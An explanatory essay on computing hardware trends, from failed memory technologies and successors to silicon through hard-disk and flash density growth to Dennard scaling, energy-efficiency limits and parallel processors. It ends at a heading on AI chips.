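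Bubble memory, developed at Bell Labs in the late 1960s, stored bits as tiny magnetised spots that moved through a thin film. It kept its data without power and had no moving parts, so companies expected it to replace magnetic disks. Intel's 1979 bubble chip held a megabit, 16 times as much as the newest conventional memory chips. At the 26-month doubling time that Mollick measured for conventional chips, they would have taken 8.7 years to catch up, but they did so in about seven. Bubble memory competed mainly with disks, however, because conventional chips were much faster. The first small hard disk for personal computers, in 1980, stored 40 times as much as Intel's chip. Texas Instruments left the business in 1981 and Intel later in the decade. Bubble memory survived for a time in military and industrial equipment that had to withstand dust and vibration.

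3D XPoint is the most recent case. Intel and Micron announced it in 2015 as up to 1,000 times faster than flash, the memory in solid-state drives, and ten times denser than ordinary computer memory. The Optane drives that Intel sold from 2017 responded about ten times as fast as flash drives, because the thousandfold figure covered only the memory cell and not the electronics around it. Meanwhile, flash makers went from stacking 32 layers of cells to more than 200, which kept flash far cheaper. Micron withdrew in 2021, and Intel followed in July 2022, writing off $559 million of inventory.

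These cases do not all have the same cause. Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide would have required a new industry to support them, while Optane drives fitted the same sockets as flash drives and failed on price. Some of the technologies did what their inventors promised, but every promise compared a future product with the incumbent of the day, and the incumbent kept improving. If IBM had put its X-ray money into better lenses, optical lithography might have improved even faster. But Henderson warned that expecting a rival to win can also help it win, because the rival gets more money and the old technology gets too little to keep improving.

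### Were twenty successors waiting?

Kurzweil said at the *Information Technology Symposium* in 2000 that there were "at least twenty paradigms waiting to take over" from Moore's law. He added that nobody could necessarily tell which would prevail, but that one "invariably" does.

The claim that there are many candidates holds up well, since lithography alone had up to seven for a single generation of chips. The claim that the winner is unpredictable holds up even better, and Kurzweil's own predictions support it. His favourite candidate was carbon nanotubes, cylinders of carbon atoms that can serve as transistors. In 2019 a team at MIT built a working 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, a number that silicon microprocessors passed in the late 1970s. The processors on sale in 2026 still have silicon channels. He also called the third dimension the "most obvious" way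 past flat chips, and he was right. Flash memory is now built in three dimensions, and chipmakers plan to stack silicon transistors. But these are silicon devices that extend the old paradigm, and he expected a new one.

The weak part of Kurzweil's claim is the word "invariably." Suppose each of 20 candidates has a one in five chance of working. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If each has a one in 20 chance, it drops to 64%. Both figures assume that the candidates fail independently, but in practice they all face the same fast-improving incumbent and compete for the same money. A long list of candidates makes a successor more likely but cannot guarantee one, and a chart that shows only past winners makes the supply look more reliable than it was. The claim is also hard to refute because Kurzweil gave no date by which a successor must have appeared, so the lack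 of one doesn't count against it as long as silicon keeps improving.

### The present candidates

Of the replacements, transistors made from two-dimensional materials are the closest to being made in existing factories. Materials such as molybdenum disulfide form sheets three atoms thick, and a gate can shut off a channel that thin very effectively, whereas silicon conducts badly when only a few nanometres thick. In 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors, although it ran at kilohertz speeds. The next step was to make such devices on production equipment. *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026) reports that imec, ASML and TSMC have built both polarities of transistor on a standard 300-millimetre wafer, with gates 28 nanometres long and a gate spacing of 50 nanometres,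 close to the 48 nanometres of the newest silicon generation.

In this test 94% of the devices worked, which is excellent for a laboratory but far too low for a product. If each transistor works with a probability of 0.94, a circuit of 100 transistors works about once in 500 attempts. A chip with 100 billion transistors and no spare parts would need a failure rate about nine billion times lower to have an even chance that every transistor worked.

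Optical computing uses light to perform calculations. When beams of light pass through a network of adjustable components on a chip, their combined intensities give the result of multiplying a matrix by a vector, which is most of the computation in AI models. In 2025 the start-up Lightmatter described such a processor, which ran standard image and language models with nearly the accuracy of ordinary digital arithmetic. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. Nvidia's H100, an electronic AI chip from 2022, is rated at about 1.4 trillion per watt for 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying with light uses very little energy, but the chip has to convert every number from electrical to optical form and back, and components for guiding light are micrometres across, while transistors measure tens of nanometres. Light is better established as a way to carry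 data between chips.

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and for years the main obstacle has been their error rate. In December 2024 Google reported that it could reduce errors by spreading one unit of information over more qubits, which had been a goal of the field for almost 30 years. Each step from a 3 × 3 grid to 5 × 5 and then 7 × 7 cut the error rate by about half. In 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that a machine with fewer than a million imperfect qubits, compared with the 105 on Google's chip, could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, in under a week.

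Progress on that scale could still be fast, but quantum computers would not replace ordinary ones. Quantum algorithms offer a large advantage only on particular problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, and none for spreadsheets, web pages and most other software. Quantum computers also need conventional chips to control them and correct their errors.

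## Data storage on magnetic disks and flash memory

In lithography, the old method lasted longer than experts expected and its successor came late, so the two forecasting errors offset each other. Hard disk engineers, by contrast, forecast the limit of their established method fairly accurately, but the replacement arrived about a decade after the method reached that limit. Flash memory approached its own limit at about the same time and got past it with almost no pause.

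### Why bits on a disk cannot shrink forever

A hard disk stores data in a magnetic film, 10 to 20 nanometres thick, on a spinning platter. The film consists of tiny crystals called grains, each magnetized in one of two opposite directions. A write head, a very small electromagnet, passes over the film and stores each bit by magnetizing all the grains in a patch in the same direction. A read head senses where the direction changes between patches. The number of bits per square inch, or areal density, determines how much a platter can hold.

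Engineers have to shrink the magnetic patches on a disk to raise its storage density, but this brings three requirements into conflict, as Plumer, van Ek and Cain explain in *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (2012).

A patch needs enough grains to be readable, because irregular grains make its edge ragged and the signal-to-noise ratio rises only with the square root of the number of grains. A patch with a quarter as many grains has half the ratio. Disks once used thousands of grains per bit. By 2014 they used about 20, close to the practical minimum, according to Jan-Ulrich Thiele of the disk maker Seagate in *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014). Smaller bits therefore need smaller grains.

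Small grains, however, lose their data. Heat constantly jostles a grain, and sooner or later it flips:

average time before a flip = e^(KV / k_BT) / f₀

K is the energy per unit volume that holds the grain's magnetism in place, V is the grain's volume, k_BT is the thermal energy, and f₀ is the number of times per second that heat gives the grain a chance to flip, between a billion and a trillion. Engineers want KV to be at least 60 times k_BT, which makes the average time before a flip millions of years or more. At a ratio of 40, the average falls to between three days and seven and a half years. Shrinking the grain by 13% in each dimension lowers the ratio from 60 to 40.

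Engineers can compensate with a material that has a higher K, but the field needed to write a bit rises roughly in proportion. The strongest practical material for the tip of a write head reaches 2.4 tesla. Disk makers adopted it in the late 1990s and have found nothing better.

### Growth rates from 1956 to 2025

IBM's first disk drive stored 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956. By 2015 the figure was a trillion, an average growth rate of 41% a year, according to the Computer History Museum's *2014*. The rate varied a great deal in between:

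| Period | Growth per year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–71 | 50% | General refinement |
| 1971–91 | 25% | Thin-film heads, from 1979 |
| 1991–97 | 60% | Magnetoresistive read heads |
| 1997–2003 | 100% | Giant magnetoresistive read heads |
| 2003–06 | about 23% | Old recording method near its limit |
| 2006–10 | about 41% | Perpendicular recording |
| 2010–12 | about 19% | Perpendicular recording maturing |
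| 2012–21 | about 4.5% | No new method in volume |
| 2021–25 | about 18% | Heat-assisted recording, from 2024 |

The rates for 1991 to 2003 come from Grochowski and Halem (2003), *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*. The rates after 2003 are approximate because they are calculated from densities that several sources give for particular years. Sources also differ on the earlier rates. Physics Today (1995) gave growth from about 1990 as "at least 40%", rather than 60%.

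The first heads were coils wound around blocks of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. IBM's thin-film heads of 1979 were built up from deposited layers, much as chips are, so they could be smaller and more precise. In both kinds, the magnetic field of each passing bit induced a small voltage in a coil, and this signal weakened as bits shrank. Magnetoresistive heads instead contain a material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. In the "giant" version, current flows through two magnetic layers with a thin copper layer between them, and the resistance changes by 10 to 15% depending on whether the two layers are magnetized in the same direction. Later heads replaced the copper with an insulator that electrons tunnel through, which raised the change to about 100%.

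Better read heads explain only part of the surge around 2000. Plumer and colleagues give at least as much credit to improved write heads and, above all, to better magnetic films. These gains multiplied one another, just as finer lines and larger chips multiplied to raise transistor counts.

Until 2005, disk drives magnetized each bit parallel to the disk's surface. Perpendicular recording magnetizes bits at right angles to the surface, and a soft magnetic layer under the film acts as part of the write head. This produces a much stronger field, so the film can have a higher K and remain writable. Shun-ichi Iwasaki of Tohoku University had shown the advantages of perpendicular recording in 1976, 29 years before Toshiba sold the first drive that used it.

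### Kryder's law

In 2005 Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* named the growth in disk density after Mark Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer. It reported that density had risen 50-million-fold since 1956, which is 25.6 doublings in 49 years, or one every 23 months. That is about the pace of Moore's law, so the figures do not support the article's description of Moore's law as "a snail's pace" by comparison.

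The name soon came to refer to faster growth. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) defines the law as a 1,000-fold increase every 10.5 years, or a doubling every 13 months, and reports that analysts and storage experts already thought this impossible with existing technology. The Register (2014) defines it as slightly more than a doubling every two years. The 13-month version fits only the years of the surge, which ended before the law was named, so a projection from 2005 at that rate would have been wrong almost immediately.

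### Christensen's study of when to switch

Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) is the most detailed study of S-curves inside disk drives, and it covers the years before the surge. Christensen, of Harvard Business School, gathered the specifications of disk drives that manufacturers announced in the 1970s and 1980s, largely from the yearly *Disk/Trend Report*, and interviewed dozens of industry executives. He then tracked when each firm replaced individual components, especially heads and disks, and what density it had reached by then.

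Across the whole industry, components followed S-curves and new ones replaced old ones, but firms judged the same component mature at very different points. IBM gave up ferrite heads in its leading drives in 1979. Hitachi and Fujitsu kept grinding them finer for most of the 1980s and reached densities several times higher than IBM had managed with them. A chart of IBM's ferrite drives would have made the technology look near its limit when it still had years of progress ahead.

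Christensen suggested, much as Henderson did for lithography, that a component can stop improving because a firm believes it has reached its limit. He also found that firms that switched early to a new technology gained no lasting advantage over those that extended the old one. An S-curve therefore describes an industry's history reasonably well but is a poor guide to when a particular firm should switch.

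His evidence covers a few components in one industry, and Hitachi and Fujitsu were unusually capable manufacturers, so a weaker firm might have been hurt by waiting to switch. Every firm also had to abandon ferrite eventually. But the study gives a useful way to tell whether a technology has reached a real limit or has only been abandoned, which is to see whether the firms still trying to improve it have also stopped making progress.

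### The plateau and the wait for heat

Disk drives met that standard in the 2010s, when density barely rose even though Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba, the only large makers left, were all still trying to increase it. Tom's Hardware reported that density had stayed at around 1.1 terabits per square inch for several years while the capacity of the largest drives doubled, from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 20 in 2021. Makers increased capacity partly by filling drives with helium, which causes less drag than air and allows more and thinner platters.

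Engineers predicted the plateau. In 2000 Thompson and Best, two IBM researchers, warned that grains could not shrink much below ten nanometres and that progress would slow substantially at ten to 100 times the densities of the day. Drives then held roughly ten gigabits per square inch, which put the slowdown between about 100 gigabits and one terabit. *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*, an IEEE Magnetics Society talk abstract written when drives held about 300 gigabits per square inch, put the limit of perpendicular recording near one terabit. Grochowski and Halem were more optimistic in 2003, noting that earlier forecasts of a limit had "all been proven wrong". That was true of the earlier forecasts, but the later ones were correct to within a small factor.

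The forecasts held up because they were based on grain size, which was hard to change. Thiele reports that density rose 20-fold after the heat problem first appeared, at 35 gigabits per square inch, without smaller grains. Manufacturers instead made the grains more uniform and the write fields sharper. By the early 2010s there was little room left for such improvements. At 1.1 terabits per square inch, a bit covers about 590 square nanometres, which is enough for about ten grains of the usual six nanometres, counting the gaps between them. *Impact of intergrain spin transfer torques due to huge thermal gradients* (2017) gives the same number of grains per bit.

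Heat-assisted recording avoids the conflict by briefly making the film easy to write. A laser and a tiny metal antenna heat a spot less than 50 nanometres wide almost to the temperature at which the film loses its magnetism. The head writes the bit, and the spot cools in about a nanosecond. The film can therefore be an iron-platinum alloy with a very high K, which keeps smaller grains stable at normal temperatures.

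Seagate demonstrated heat-assisted magnetic recording in 2002. In 2013 it expected to sell drives using the technique around 2016, and in 2017 it promised them for late 2018. Seagate says it launched them in January 2024. They stored 3.2 terabytes on each platter, above the three-terabyte limit of perpendicular recording. Plumer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that laboratory demonstrations had historically been about two years ahead of products. But drives on sale in 2025 had a density that laboratories first demonstrated in 2012, according to *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025), a review of the storage market by the engineer David Rosenthal.

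Growth has since resumed, but more slowly than before. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) gives a density of 2,130 gigabits per square inch for the densest disk of 2025 and an average growth rate of 8.5% a year since 2012. Density grew about 4.5% a year up to 2021 and about 18% a year afterwards, although the second figure may be too high because it compares typical large drives in 2021 with the best drive of 2025. An industry roadmap from 2014, described in AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014), projected growth of 30% a year and a density of ten terabits per square inch by 2025, about five times the density actually reached.

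### How flash memory grew upwards

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer that traps electrons. The trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and the chip reads a bit by testing that voltage. A cell can hold several bits if the chip can distinguish enough levels of charge. Three bits need eight levels, and four bits need 16.

Manufacturers shrank flat cells until about 2015, when they reached roughly 15 nanometres. A cell that small holds so few electrons that losing a handful can change the stored value, and the charge in neighbouring cells disturbs the reading. Disks have a similar problem, since a bit stored in too few grains is also unreliable.

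Samsung began selling a stacked chip with 24 layers of cells in August 2013, while its competitors were still shrinking the cells on flat chips. To make a stacked chip, a manufacturer deposits dozens of alternating films, etches deep holes through all of them and coats the inside of each hole with the charge-trapping material. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses a layer. Toshiba published the method in 2007, so it was ready several years before flat chips reached the limit of shrinking. Stacking also let manufacturers go back to larger cells, which hold more electrons.

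Stacking flash memory cells costs less than stacking logic, because one etching step cuts through all the layers. SK hynix was making chips with 128 layers in 2019, Micron reached 232 in 2022, and SK hynix began producing a 321-layer chip in late 2024. Samsung has since described one with more than 400.

Flash density rose 31% a year between 2012 and 2025, to 18,600 gigabits per square inch. Based on these figures, disks in 2012 held about a third more data per square inch than flash chips. By 2025, flash chips held almost nine times as much as disks.

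Stacking also shows signs of maturing. The number of layers doubled about every 2.5 years between 2013 and 2019, but only about every 3.8 years between 2019 and 2024. Very deep holes are hard to etch straight, so manufacturers now etch tall chips in two or three sections and join them. Each extra section adds cost.

### Price per terabyte and the shortage of 2025 and 2026

Prices tell a different story from density. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, give a simple rule. If density grows at a rate α and the cost of each unit of area stays the same, the cost per bit falls each year by

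β = α / (1 + α)

The density of flash grew 31% a year between 2012 and 2025, which would have cut the cost per bit by 24% a year if the price of a square inch had stayed the same. Lauhoff and Shahidi report a fall of only 17% a year, to about $70 per terabyte in 2025. The price of a square inch of flash roughly tripled over that period because stacked chips need more processing. Disk density grew 8.5% a year, which would have cut the cost per bit by 8% a year, but it fell 13% a year, to $15 per terabyte, because the price of a square inch halved. These costs are revenue divided by bits sold, so they include changes in profit margins. Flash went from about 8.6 times the price of disk per terabyte to 4.7 times.

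This is why disks are still in use after a decade of slow growth. Flash has replaced them in phones and laptops, where speed, size and resistance to knocks matter more. But about 81% of installed capacity in data centres is still on disk, according to a Western Digital presentation that Rosenthal describes.

Then demand from AI data centres pushed prices up. By September 2025 customers were waiting more than a year for the largest disks, and Western Digital was raising the price of every drive it made. Prices for NAND, the standard type of flash, rose for about 18 months (Han, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, 2026). In July 2026 suppliers were asking for contract price increases of about 30% for the third quarter (Li, *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, 2026). The market research firm TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar*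 (2026) that flash and working memory would together take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

The five listed flash makers took in $86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 25% more than in the second, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *TrendForce数据* (2026). In all of 2025, the industry shipped about a billion terabytes at about $70 each, or $70 billion. If third-quarter shipments in 2026 were between the 2025 quarterly average and a third above it, flash cost roughly $260 to $345 per terabyte, four or five times the 2025 price. The long-run trend in flash prices had fallen through that range between 2016 and 2018.

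By late 2026 the rise in prices was nearly over. In October TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter (Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026)), but by December it expected only a slight increase. However, buyers had already reserved half of the 2027 supply, and manufacturers were reluctant to expand. Memory prices have risen sharply and fallen back before, as in 2016 and 2017, so the long-term trend has probably not ended. But on price-performance, Kurzweil's preferred measure, flash lost about eight years of improvement in 18 months, even though no technology had reached a limit.

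### A pause of twelve years and a pause of almost none

Density gains in planar flash had nearly stopped when stacked chips arrived, but overall density kept rising without a pause. Cost per bit took longer to benefit, because early stacked chips were expensive to make and most of the industry's output was still planar until about 2017. The pause in flash therefore lasted between zero and about three years, depending on whether it is measured by density or cost per bit. For disks it lasted about 12 years, from the slowdown around 2012 to the first heat-assisted drives in 2024.

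The long pause left disk density far below its old trend. If density had kept growing at 41% a year from the one terabit per square inch of 2014, it would have reached about 44 terabits by 2025. The best disk had about a twentieth of that, which the old trend would have reached in 2016. To return to the trend, density would have to grow faster than 41% a year for a long time, and at 18% a year it is still falling further behind. Since 2012, disk density has resembled the Step And Wait model more than a smooth exponential.

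New disk technologies also arrived at irregular intervals. Thin-film heads came in 1979, magnetoresistive heads in 1991, giant magnetoresistive heads in 1997, perpendicular recording in 2005 and heat-assisted recording in 2024, leaving gaps of 12, 6, 8 and 19 years. The basic design of flash has changed only once, so there is no interval to measure.

Researchers expect heat-assisted recording to reach about four terabits per square inch if manufacturers can shrink the grains to 4.3 nanometres, according to *Multi-level recording in dual-layer FePt-C granular film for heat-assisted magnetic recording* (2023). If density grows 18% a year, disks would reach that limit in under four years. One proposal for going further is to store data in two stacked magnetic layers, similar to the stacking that flash makers did on a much larger scale. Another is to pattern the disk into separate dots that each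 hold one bit, which calculations suggest could reach ten terabits. The write head would then have to hit dots about 12 nanometres apart and reverse its field within a nanosecond or two, and small variations in the disk's speed would make it miss.

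## Clock speed, energy limits and the move to parallel chips

Hard disks barely improved for 12 years and then started to improve again, but processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped rising rapidly around 2005, and that rapid growth has not resumed. Chipmakers responded by putting many processors on one chip. As a result, performance in graphics and artificial intelligence has kept growing very quickly, but programs that must run their steps in order have gained far less.

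### Why smaller transistors used to run faster for free

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) showed how to shrink a MOS transistor so that it still works properly. The method divides the transistor's length, width, insulator thickness and voltages by the same factor κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same, because a field is voltage divided by distance.

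The gate stores charge like a capacitor, and its capacitance is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator:

capacitance: (1/κ²) / (1/κ) = 1/κ

The current per unit of width does not change, and the width is κ times smaller, so the current also falls to 1/κ. The time a transistor needs to switch is the charge it has to move divided by the current:

delay = capacitance × voltage / current = (1/κ × 1/κ) / (1/κ) = 1/κ

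power per transistor = voltage × current = 1/κ × 1/κ = 1/κ²

Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so

power per unit of area = (1/κ²) / (1/κ²) = 1

Engineers call this Dennard scaling. With κ at 1.4, the usual value for one generation, a chip had twice as many transistors in the same area, ran them 1.4 times as fast and gave off no more heat. *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (National Research Council, 2012) explains that the energy of one switch, which is power times delay, falls by a factor of κ³. The same amount of electricity could therefore power about 2.7 times as much switching.

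Dennard's group tested the rule on two sets of transistors, one with an insulator 100 nanometres thick and the other 20 nanometres (κ = 5). When they plotted the smaller transistor's voltages and currents at five times their size, the curves nearly matched those of the larger one. They also reported two exceptions to the rule. Signals along the wires would not speed up, because thinner wires have more resistance. The drop in gate voltage needed to turn a transistor off stays the same however small the transistor is.

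### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the current doesn't stop but falls tenfold with each fixed step down in voltage. The size of that step depends on temperature and is at least 60 millivolts at room temperature. Dennard's group noted that cooling would shrink it, but each generation would have to run at 1/κ of the previous absolute temperature. A single generation would take a chip from room temperature to about −59 °C.

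Lowering the threshold therefore makes switched-off transistors leak much more. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues assume that leakage changes 100-fold for a 160-millivolt change in threshold, or tenfold for every 80 millivolts. At that rate, dividing a threshold of 400 millivolts by 1.4 raises leakage about 27-fold, and dividing it by 1.4 again raises leakage another tenfold.

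The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold, or transistors switch slowly, so it got stuck as well. Chips ran on 5 volts until the mid-1990s. The voltage then fell roughly in line with feature size until the 130-nanometre generation of about 2001, which used about 1.3 volts. Chips of the early 2020s still needed about 0.7 volts. With the voltage fixed, the derivation gives a different answer:

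energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage² = 1/κ

power per unit of area at the same clock speed = κ² transistors × 1/κ = κ

Each generation of chips now produces 1.4 times as much heat even if the clock speed does not change, and twice as much if the clock speeds up as it used to. Some of the leakage was deliberate. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a chip uses the least energy for a given speed when leakage is about 30% of the power spent on switching, so designers lowered threshold voltages until leakage reached roughly that level.

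The industry knew about the problem long before it became serious. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum comment, points to a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi that gave scaling guidelines up to 2004 and included a section on the threshold voltage. The commenter adds that nobody could be sure whether someone would find a way around the limit. There was some reason for hope, because the switch to CMOS had already ended one power crisis in the 1980s by cutting a processor's power about tenfold, which let the industry stay at 5 volts for four generations.

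No replacement of that kind was ready in 2005. High-k insulators and FinFETs later greatly reduced leakage, but the 60-millivolt limit applies to them too. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rule a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. This is true if all the transistors run at full speed. Transistor counts kept rising after the rule failed because designers held the clock speed down and kept parts of each chip idle at any moment.

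### Clock speeds and single-processor performance

Faster transistors were only part of the reason clock speeds had risen. Between Intel's 80386 and its Pentium 4, features shrank 16-fold, which by Dennard's rule makes transistors about 16 times as fast. According to *CPU DB*, clock speed rose 200-fold. Most of the remaining factor of 12 came from pipelining. The 80386 split each instruction into two stages, and late versions of the Pentium 4 used more than 30. Shorter stages let the clock run faster, although each cycle does less work.

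Engineers could not repeat that gain indefinitely, and it also added to the heat. Over the same period the voltage fell only fourfold, so power per unit area should have risen by 16 × 200 / 4², or 200-fold. Designers limited the rise to 32-fold between 1985 and 2005, partly by switching off the clock in idle circuits.

Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and the company cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors ran at 6.2 GHz in short bursts, a rise of about 2.5% a year. At the earlier rate of 40% a year they would have reached about 3,200 GHz.

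The standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson tracks how fast processors run ordinary programs. The first rate below comes from an older edition. The others come from *Impact of Technology on Computer Architecture*, lecture notes by Alameldeen and Shriraman (2021) that draw on a later edition.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the mid-1980s | 25% | 3.1 years |
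| Mid-1980s to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–11 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011 to about 2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| After about 2015 | 3–4% | 18–23 years |

At 52% a year, performance would have risen about 530-fold between 2003 and 2018. These rates imply a rise of only about ninefold.

Even that may overstate the progress of single processors. Many of the test scores after 2003 come from software that automatically spreads work over several processors. One of the tests, Libquantum, also became 18 times faster on the same chip design purely because compilers improved. However, the last row probably makes the slowdown look too severe, since it covers the years when Intel was stuck on its old manufacturing process. In the Geekbench test, Apple's M4 laptop chip of 2024 scores about 3,800 on a single core, against about 2,300 for the M1 of 2020. That is growth of about 13% a year, still only a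 quarter of the old rate.

Slow memory is another obstacle, because a faster clock does not help a processor while it waits for data. Between 1999 and 2017, the capacity of memory chips rose 128-fold, but the delay before they deliver data improved only 1.3-fold.

For a program that can use only one processor, performance from the old technology levelled off, no equivalent successor arrived and the long-run trend broke. This fits the cycle claim less well than the history of disk drives, where growth resumed.

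### Koomey's law

When heat is the limit, a chip's performance depends on how much computation it does per joule. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey revisits his 2011 finding that this quantity had doubled every 1.6 years since the first computers, a trend now called Koomey's law. When he reanalysed the years after 2000 separately, the doubling time was 2.6 years. Over a decade, the older rate gives a 76-fold gain and the newer one a 14-fold gain.

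Koomey's law is steadier than many trends in computing because it covers both vacuum tubes and transistors. In Electronic Design, Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD estimated that energy efficiency rose more than ten billion-fold from the mid-1940s to 2000. They also argued that efficiency at full load matters less than it seems, since most computers are idle or asleep most of the year, and that efficiency in typical use had improved faster between 2008 and 2016. Their argument is reasonable for laptops but less relevant to AI data centres, which try to keep their chips busy.

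The slowdown is milder for supercomputers. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* that supercomputers' best energy efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. The sample was 9,682 machines, according to AlphaGalileo's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. Performance doubled every 1.85 years, so the leading machines' power draw must have risen by about 7% a year.

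The derivations above help explain these figures. If a new chip generation arrives every two years and κ is exactly √2, Dennard scaling increases the computation done per joule 2.8-fold per generation, doubling it every 1.3 years. With the voltage fixed, the gain is only 1.4-fold per generation, a doubling every four years. The doubling times since 2000 lie between the two, so better designs and small cuts in voltage have made up some of the difference.

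### How far away is Landauer's limit?

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), and experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

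Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule for a 16-bit operation. That is 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit, but a single operation switches thousands of transistors. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) puts today's chips at less than a million times the minimum.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gave a much closer date, predicting that progress would hit the limit within 15 to 60 years. The early end of that range assumes that every transistor in an Intel server chip erases a bit in every computation. But the chip did about 100 computations per clock cycle, and a transistor switches at most about once per cycle, so the assumption overstates the number of bits erased at least a hundredfold.

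Ordinary silicon will probably run into other limits first. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the lowest energy per operation from two terms:

energy = (switches × energy per switch) + (wire capacitance per unit length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

A transistor needs ten to 100 times Landauer's minimum just to hold a bit reliably. Wires are the harder problem because their capacitance per unit length has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and the industry's roadmap expects no improvement for 15 years. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a wide range and combined the ranges by random sampling. Their central estimate of the limit on energy efficiency is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

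Ho and colleagues cite a doubling in GPU energy efficiency every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would reach a limit of a 200-fold gain in about 21 years, by the early 2040s. They would reach a 40-fold limit in the late 2030s and a 1,000-fold limit in about 2050. Electricity costs the buyer much less than the chip does. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000.

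*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more pessimistic floor for CMOS of about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their central estimate implies a floor of about 3 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation. Nvidia has also built a test chip that does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt, or about 10 femtojoules each. A floor is hard to interpret unless the precision of the arithmetic is given.

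All these limits apply to chips that discard the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. Reversible circuits would recover most of it, and physicists know of no fundamental minimum for the energy they need. Kurzweil would presumably call them a new paradigm. So far they are too slow and too hard to build to compete with conventional circuits.

### Many processors and Amdahl's law

Chipmakers still had more transistors to use each year, but adding them to a single processor was inefficient. By Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, a processor's performance rises only with the square root of its complexity. Doubling its transistors therefore makes it about 1.4 times as fast, while using the extra transistors for a second processor, or core, can double the work done.

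Running a processor more slowly saves power, because power is proportional to voltage² × clock speed and a slower clock needs less voltage. In an example from Alameldeen and Shriraman, a processor uses 42% as much power after dropping from 4 GHz at 1.3 volts to 3 GHz at 0.975 volts. Two of these slower processors therefore do 50% more work than the original on 84% of its power. AMD and Intel both began selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005. *The revolution inside the box*, an article in Communications of the ACM, described the move as a bet by manufacturers who had "no clear ideas left" for making a single processor faster.

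The bet pays off only if programs can divide their work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much the undivided part matters. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel on N cores, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

A program that is 95% parallel runs about 15 times faster on 64 cores than on one (1 / (0.05 + 0.95/64)), leaving about three quarters of the available computing time unused. On 128 cores it runs about 17 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster.

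John Gustafson gave the standard reply to Amdahl's law in 1988. He argued that people with bigger computers usually solve bigger problems, while the part that cannot be divided often stays the same size. If a program on 64 cores spends 5% of its time on undivided work and the rest on parallel work, a single core would need 0.05 + 0.95 × 64, or about 61, times as long to do the same job. Both formulas are correct, and which one applies depends on whether the problem grows. Gustafson's suits work that grows easily, such as weather simulations, graphics and neural networks, and Amdahl's suits fixed tasks such as opening a document.

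Supercomputers show how far parallelism can go even with general-purpose processors. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, reports that the world's fastest machine in June 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, uses about 45,000 processors with 304 active cores each and no accelerators. But supercomputer performance has stopped doubling every two years, which Morgan blames more on budgets than on technology.

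### How AI chips became a thousand times faster

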